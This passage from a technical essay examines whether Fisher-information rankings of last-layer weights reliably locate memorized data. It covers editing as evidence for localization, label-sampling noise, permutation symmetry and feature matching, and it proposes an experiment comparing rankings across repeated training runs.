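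They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer language model, and edited each fact at nine different layers. The correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, the editing method's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

The edits achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement on average at every layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. The last layer probably also accounts for much of the 94.7%. But the high success rate supports the main objection. If an edit works almost anywhere, its success at one place is poor evidence that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues add that such a test doesn't show whether the chosen place was necessary or the best available.

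*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) strengthens the objection with an experiment on truthfulness. The researchers picked the 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads whose internal values best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a standard correction at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, and worked much better than adding it at random heads. A comparison with random heads like this one usually counts as good evidence for localization.

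When the researchers then trained the best possible correction for each set of heads, the chosen heads lost their advantage. Random heads often did as well as the chosen ones and about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. Even a single head could be enough. Of 24 random heads, 5 worked as well, and none of the 5 was among the heads that best distinguished true answers. The first control had favoured the chosen heads because the researchers had used the same measurements to choose the heads and to design the correction.

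SSD has the same weakness, because it uses Fisher scores both to select the weights and to decide how much to shrink them. Applying its formula to random weights would leave most of them unchanged, which would make the selected ones look special. A fairer control would shrink the random weights by the same factors as the selected ones. DEL's control is less affected by this problem, because it resets and retrains the random channels in the same way as the chosen ones.

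One reply to the objection is that deleting weights gives better evidence of where a memory is stored than editing them does. A trained correction can add new behaviour wherever the model has room for it, but setting a weight to zero adds nothing, so a memory that disappears must have depended on that weight in some way. Deletion still doesn't prove that the weight stored the memory, because deleting a weight that only passes the information on would give the same result.

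The best reply comes from experiments in which the right weights are known in advance. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2023), Chang, Thomason and Jia trained a small, chosen set of a language model's weights to memorise a new text, then checked whether five methods could find those weights. In a separate test, they switched off the neurons each method picked for texts memorised in ordinary training and measured how much the model forgot. The five methods ranked in much the same order in both tests, and those adapted from pruning did well. Deletion can therefore be a reasonable guide to which method locates better. But even the successful methods picked neurons that the model also used for other memorised texts.

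This is compatible with the result of Boglioni and colleagues, whose SimNPO model stopped producing email addresses although the changed weights barely matched the ones storing them. SimNPO could suppress the addresses in any way that worked, while Chang and colleagues switched off only the neurons that a method had identified, and this restriction makes deletion informative about location. None of the five methods was a Fisher ranking, so how one would compare with them is unknown.

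Hase and colleagues' finding about causal tracing doesn't apply directly to Fisher scores. Tracing measures information in a model's internal values, while a true Fisher score predicts how far a small change in a weight will shift the output. True Fisher scores must therefore correlate somewhat with the effects of small edits. This makes a successful edit less informative, because changing weights chosen for the output's sensitivity to them should have an effect wherever the model learned the behaviour. The objection that editing doesn't reveal where a model stores information applies fully to Fisher scores, and perhaps more strongly than to causal tracing.

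### Cancellation in the last layer

There is a more specific reason to doubt the last layer. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), Yeh and colleagues studied methods that trace a model's prediction back to the training examples that influenced it. A common approach multiplies the gradients of two examples and adds up the products. If the total is positive, a training step on one example also lowers the loss on the other. To save computation, researchers often use only the last layer, where the product is

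(a · a′) × (e · e′)

This is the same comparison of two examples' features and errors as in Sweeney's Fisher alignment, but without the squares.

Yeh and colleagues argue that the features entering the last layer reflect a lot of processing that most examples share. This makes the first factor large for almost every pair of examples, while the sign of the second factor depends on whether their errors agree. Many training examples therefore get large positive or negative scores, and their effects on the weights largely cancel. Deleting the examples with the highest scores often changes the model's prediction very little.

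Using the gradients of the word embeddings reduces the problem, because two texts affect the same embedding only if they share a word. These gradients pass back through all the later layers, so they also reflect how the model processes the words. In deletion tests on three text classification tasks, this method did much better than last-layer methods at finding the examples that mattered.

A Fisher score uses squared gradients, which can't cancel. But during training, large gradients of opposite sign may still offset each other and leave a weight where it was, so a last-layer weight can rank high on a dataset that barely moved it.

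The contrast score has the same limitation, because it doesn't measure whether two datasets push a weight in the same or opposite directions. A Fisher score computed after training can't show this, but it would be visible from a record of the direction of each dataset's updates during training.

Yeh and colleagues looked for influential examples rather than weights to change, so their result doesn't show that the embeddings are a better place to remove information. When Eichin and colleagues set embedding parameters to zero, the model also got worse at handling ordinary text.

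## Whether the same weights are found when the model is trained again

A Fisher ranking describes one trained model, and training the model again may change it. Four things can make two rankings differ:

- the examples that go into the score
- the labels that a program draws at random to estimate the true Fisher
- the order of the training data
- the random initial weights

The examples and the sampled labels affect only the measurement, so we can reduce their influence without retraining, but the order of the data and the initial weights change the model itself.

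### Noise from sampled labels

Soen and Sun worked out in 2021 how much an estimate of the true Fisher information varies when it uses labels sampled from the model's predictions. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

The noise is easy to calculate for a last-layer weight. Suppose the model gives a class probability p. The squared error for that class is (1 − p)² with probability p, and p² otherwise. For one sampled label, therefore:

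variance of the squared error = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)²

At p = 0.5, either label gives a squared error of 0.25, so sampling the label adds no noise. At p = 0.99, the average squared error is 0.0099, but its standard deviation is 0.0975, about ten times as large. Estimating that average with a typical error of 10% would take about 9,700 sampled labels. For a token with a probability of 0.001, it would take about 100,000. Most tokens in a language model's vocabulary are less likely than that at any given position, so a ranking from a few hundred sampled labels would depend heavily on which tokens happened to be sampled.

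The last layer doesn't need sampled labels. *Tradeoffs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators* (Soen and Sun, 2024) compares the squared gradient with an estimate that uses the second derivative of the log-likelihood. In the last layer, each logit is linear in its weights, so the second derivative is the same for every label and gives the exact score.

They tested both estimates on a four-layer network that classifies handwritten digits, drawing 5,000 labels for one test image. The squared gradient was noisiest in the last layer, where its variance was close in size to the Fisher information. The second derivative had no noise in that layer but was noisier than the squared gradient in the other three.

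### The choice of examples

Even exact scores depend on which examples the researcher uses. Soen and Sun split the variance of an estimated score into two parts. With N examples and one sampled label for each, it is

variance of the score = (variance between examples + average variance from labels) ÷ N

The exact formula for the true score removes the variation that comes from labels. The empirical score still has this variation because it uses the one label each example happens to have, which could have been different in another sample from the same source. If the model's probabilities are accurate, a fresh sample of data will therefore change the empirical score more than the true one.

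Estimating scores for rare features takes the most data. Suppose a feature equals 1 on 1% of examples and 0 on the rest, and the model's error is the same each time. The typical error in the weight's score is about 44% with 500 examples and about 10% with 10,000. In the comparison for ICLR Blogposts, 500 examples were enough to protect old tasks, but they may be too few to rank the weights for a rare feature.

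Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues (2024), in *Information Guided Regularization for Fine-tuning Language Models*, tested how using less data affects the scores of the parameters in BERT, an early language model. They computed empirical scores on all of WikiText-103, about 100 million words of Wikipedia, and again on smaller samples. The table shows the correlation between the two sets of scores for the top-ranked parameters, averaged over the layers.

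| Share of the text used | Top 5% | Top 1% | Top 0.5% | Top 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.29 |

They conclude that 1% to 5% of the text gives reliable estimates. That is at least a million words, so the result doesn't justify using a few hundred examples. The 5% sample also did better than the 10% sample in every column, which suggests that chance in drawing the samples affected the figures.

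For the top 0.25%, the correlations varied a lot between layers. With 1% of the text, they averaged 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.48, so some layers must have agreed poorly. A correlation between scores also doesn't measure how many weights the two top lists share. Still, the experiment shows that sampling noise is manageable for common content in a large model. It used the same trained BERT throughout, so it can't show what would happen if the model were trained again.

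### Why feature numbers change between runs

Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with the weights into and out of them, leaves its predictions unchanged, a property called permutation symmetry. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculate in *Git Re-Basin* that a small network with three layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent arrangements, and ResNet-50 has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹. Only the randomness of training determines which arrangement a run ends up with.

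The labels fix which output stands for which class. If the first row of the last layer belongs to cats in one run, it belongs to cats in every run, whereas the first column can belong to a different feature each time.

The six-weight example shows how this affects a ranking. The table gives the empirical scores for dataset A, and run 2 is the same network as run 1 with its two features swapped.

| | Run 1, feature 1 | Run 1, feature 2 | Run 2, feature 1 | Run 2, feature 2 | Class total in both runs |
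|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| class 1 | 0.36 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.36 | 0.3825 |
| class 2 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| class 3 | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.0425 |

The top weight is (class 1, feature 1) in run 1 and (class 1, feature 2) in run 2. The two runs share none of their top three weights, although the networks make identical predictions on every input.

In practice, separate runs differ in more than the order of their features. A feature may have a different scale in each run, or one run may use several features to represent what another represents with one. Some features may have no counterpart in the other run.

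Runs that start from the same pretrained model largely avoid the problem of mismatched features, because feature 1 begins as the same feature in all of them. The features can still come to differ between runs if fine-tuning changes them.

A fine-tuning run can also fail outright. Sharma and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 7 of 20 runs of the larger version of BERT failed on a grammar task. All 30 of Sharma and colleagues' own runs, which used smaller batches, succeeded. It makes sense to check that every run performs normally before comparing rankings.

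### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two unrelated rankings of n weights share k² ÷ n of their top k by chance, on average. For the top 32 of ResNet-20's 640 last-layer weights, that is 1.6 weights, a top-k overlap of 5%. Two random lists of this length would share five or more weights about 2% of the time. For the top 1% of Llama-3.1-8B's last-layer weights, the expected overlap is 1%, or about 52,500 weights. Reporting only the number of shared weights could therefore make a chance result look impressive.

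This baseline is too low if both rankings favour the same classes. Suppose the dataset contains only cats, and in both runs all 32 top weights are in the cat row. The row has 64 weights, so two random choices of 32 would share 16 on average. An overlap of 50% would then be no evidence that the runs agree on the features.

A fairer baseline is the average overlap over many random shuffles of one run's feature columns, with each column kept intact. This is how much two runs would overlap, on average, if they matched on the classes but not on the features.

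### Matching the features first

*Git Re-Basin* describes several ways of undoing the reordering. The simplest one for a last-layer comparison matches features by their activations:

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record their final features.
2. For every possible pair of features, one from each network, measure how closely their values agree across the inputs.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total agreement, which standard algorithms can do exactly.
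4. Put the second network's last-layer columns in the matching order and compare the rankings.

This method can match each layer separately, so a last-layer comparison needs only the final features. Ainsworth and colleagues found that using correlations to measure agreement worked as well as their main version. Correlations also ignore differences in scale between features. The inputs used for matching should differ from the examples used for scoring. Otherwise the pairing could favour features that happen to be active on the same scored examples, which would raise the overlap.

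Another version compares the networks' weights and needs no data. It has to match all the layers together, and no efficient method can guarantee the best matching. It therefore improves one layer at a time until the matching stops changing, which usually takes seconds or a few minutes.

Ainsworth and colleagues judged a matching by gradually mixing the weights of two networks and measuring how far the loss rose along the way. The mixtures performed badly without matching. Matching removed the rise for networks trained on handwritten digits and for wide versions of ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it reduced the rise by 67%.

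The method worked less well for ResNet-20 at its normal width, which has 640 last-layer weights. Either the method missed a better pairing, or the runs differed in ways that reordering can't fix. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that features in one run are often linear mixtures of features in another, rather than one-to-one matches. So if two small networks still have little overlap after matching, we can't be sure that they store different things.

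Starting from a shared model doesn't guarantee that mixing will work either. Ainsworth and colleagues cite a study from the same year in which the loss sometimes rose between fine-tuned models.

With more than two runs, it matters what each network is matched to. *Git Re-Basin* repeatedly matches one network to the average of all the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) notes that averaging unmatched networks usually gives a network that performs badly, so the average is a poor reference. It instead merges the networks in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on. Comparing Fisher rankings doesn't require a merged network, so researchers can match every pair of runs directly.

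### Comparing curvature without matching

Some quantities, such as the class totals in the six-weight example, stay the same when the features change order. The class totals can show whether two runs depend on the same classes, or on the same tokens in a language model, but they can't locate individual weights. The eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix also stay the same. They show whether the model's sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions or spread over many, but two models can have the same eigenvalues and completely different directions.

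Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Dissecting Hessian*, compared the directions themselves. They took the k directions in which each network's loss curved most steeply within a layer, and calculated

subspace overlap = sum of squared dot products ÷ k

The sum covers every pair of directions, one from each network. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles. For random directions it averages k ÷ n, where n is the number of weights in the layer. In LeNet-5, a small image classifier with 840 last-layer weights, two sets of ten random directions would have an overlap of about 0.012 on average.

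Wu and colleagues trained five networks from different random starts for each of ten variants of LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and VGG-11. They separately compared 16 LeNet-5 networks trained with three different settings. The weights of separately trained networks are usually almost at right angles, but their k steepest directions overlapped far more than expected by chance. In most hidden layers, the overlap rose with k and peaked when k was near the number of the layer's outputs. In the last layer, the overlap was high from the first few directions, stayed roughly constant, and fell once k exceeded the number of classes. This difference follows from permutation symmetry, because training can reorder hidden units but not classes.

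The last layer's curvature is its true Fisher matrix, so this experiment is the closest available comparison of last-layer Fisher information between runs. It might seem to show that separate runs rely on largely the same weights.

Wu and colleagues' explanation for the overlap is less encouraging. Each of the steepest directions combines a pattern over the classes with the average feature vector. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the average feature vectors of any two networks point in broadly similar directions, whatever the individual features represent. For example, if the features' averages were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, two networks with these averages in unrelated orders would still have an overlap of about 0.56.

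When Wu and colleagues added a step after ReLU that shifted each feature's average to zero, the average vector no longer dominated and the peak in the overlap disappeared. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the features all being positive, and it doesn't show that the runs use the same features for the same classes.

### Do separate runs learn the same features?

If two runs learn different features, no reordering can make their last-layer rankings agree. In *Knowledge Consistency Between Neural Networks and Beyond*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2019) tested whether classifiers learn the same features by training a small additional network to reconstruct one classifier's features from another's. The classifiers were trained to recognise 200 bird species, either from the same photographs with different initial weights or from different halves of the photographs. The table gives the share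 of the variation in the features that the additional network could not reconstruct.

| Layer | Different initial weights | Different photographs |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fourth convolutional layer | 8.6% | 8.9% |
| AlexNet, fifth convolutional layer | 11.6% | 15.5% |
| VGG-16, late in the fourth block | 12.4% | 12.1% |
| VGG-16, late in the fifth block | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| ResNet-34, last convolutional layer | 77.6% | 27.5% |

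Most features of AlexNet and VGG-16 carried over from one training run to another, although less so in the later layers. A linear transformation alone accounted for roughly 70% to 80% of the variation in these networks. But a linear transformation can mix many features, while matching pairs each feature with just one other, so two runs could contain nearly the same information and still have quite different Fisher rankings after matching.

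The ResNet-34 figures are hard to interpret. Networks trained on the same photographs differed far more than networks trained on different ones, the opposite of what one would expect. The figure for the same photographs is an average over several pairs, but the figure for different photographs comes from a single pair. Liang and colleagues attribute the instability to overfitting, since the dataset was small for such a deep network.

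They also kept only the part of one network's features that the other network could reconstruct, then retrained the layers above. Accuracy rose from about 43% to 45% for VGG-16 and from 35% to 38% for ResNet-18, so features that two runs share may be more useful than those found in only one. This is a reason to prefer located weights that appear in several runs, if the features can be matched well enough to recognise those weights.

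Evidence from language models also suggests that predictions are more stable than features. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared ten separately trained models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. For each model, Picozzi used a distance based on Fisher information to measure how much its next-token predictions differed between every pair of texts in a common set. The ranking of pairs by distance was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Rankings based on distances between internal features were less similar, with correlations of 0.62 in the middle layers and 0.61 in the last.

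Permutation symmetry can't explain this gap, because reordering the features doesn't change the distances between them. The models must also have differed in how they scaled or mixed their features, or in what the features represented. Picozzi points out that any invertible linear change to a layer's features leaves the predictions unchanged if the next layer compensates for it. When Picozzi applied random changes of this kind, agreement between the features fell steadily, but agreement between the predictions stayed the same.

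A controlled experiment supports the view that the data determine the geometry of the predictions. Picozzi trained three kinds of model on pairs of artificial languages with the same word frequencies but different rules. Changing the language changed the distances between predictions almost exactly as expected, while changing the kind of model had little effect on them.

The ten language models came from different developers and differed in size and design, so they were much less alike than repeated runs of one model would be. Picozzi also applied Fisher information to predictions and features, not to weights. The results don't measure how well last-layer rankings would agree across runs, but they show that similar predictions are weak evidence for similar weights.

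### An experiment on repeated runs

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether last-layer Fisher rankings agree between repeated runs. Lanyon and colleagues used 75 separately trained networks to study selective synaptic dampening, but measured accuracy after unlearning and did not compare the selected weights. The comparisons by Wu, Liang and their colleagues don't separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the data order.

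*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) is a useful example of how to report this kind of test. It looks for the attention heads that let written words in a picture mislead an image model. The researchers retrained the tool that ranks the heads, but did not retrain the models. In one version of the image model CLIP, the rankings from three random seeds had rank correlations of at least 0.989.

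Results for another model, InternVL, were less stable. The overlap between two selections (the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either) fell from 1.0 in the shallowest selected layer to 0.25 in the deepest. Intervening on the selected heads had no effect in this model, which the researchers take as a sign that it had no localised circuit.

An experiment on last-layer Fisher rankings could use ResNet-20 and the 500 labelled noise images that Bernstein and colleagues added to CIFAR-10. It should also include a wider version of the network, since matching works better there. The main steps would be:

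1. Combine five sets of initial weights with five data orders, and train a network for each of the 25 combinations.
2. Train another 25 networks in the same way, but without the noise images.
3. Compute the exact true score and the empirical score for every last-layer weight, along with contrast scores that compare the noise images with photographs of the same classes.
4. Match the final features of each pair of networks, using photographs that played no part in training or scoring.
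5. Compare the top 32 weights before and after matching.

The 25 networks trained with noise form 300 pairs. Of these, 50 share only their initial weights, 50 share only their data order and 200 share neither. Comparing these groups would show how much each source of randomness matters. Computing the scores separately on two halves of the noise images would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of examples.

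Two controls would help to interpret the results. Shuffling the features of a trained network gives an equivalent network, so the overlap after matching should be 100%. If it isn't, the matching program has an error. Training ten new last layers with weight decay on one network's fixed features should also give almost complete overlap.

The networks trained without noise are the most important control. Scores for the noise images can still be computed on these networks, and they may pick out much the same weights. If they do, the agreement between runs comes from how the networks process the images, not from memorising them.

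The overlap should be reported relative to the average for shuffled columns:

adjusted overlap = (observed overlap − shuffled overlap) ÷ (1 − shuffled overlap)

The adjusted overlap is 0 if the runs agree no better than they would with shuffled features, and 1 if they select exactly the same weights. With an observed overlap of 50% and a shuffled overlap of 30%, it is 0.29. Researchers should also try several list lengths, because a cut-off at 32 includes the 32nd weight and excludes the 33rd even if their scores are almost equal. The 300 pairs aren't independent, since each network appears in 24 of them, so estimates of uncertainty should resample whole networks instead of pairs.

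If only the runs with the same initial weights agreed, the located weights would be specific to runs that start from those initial weights. If runs with different initial weights also agreed, and those trained without noise did not, that would be much stronger evidence that the last layer stores the noise images in a repeatable way.
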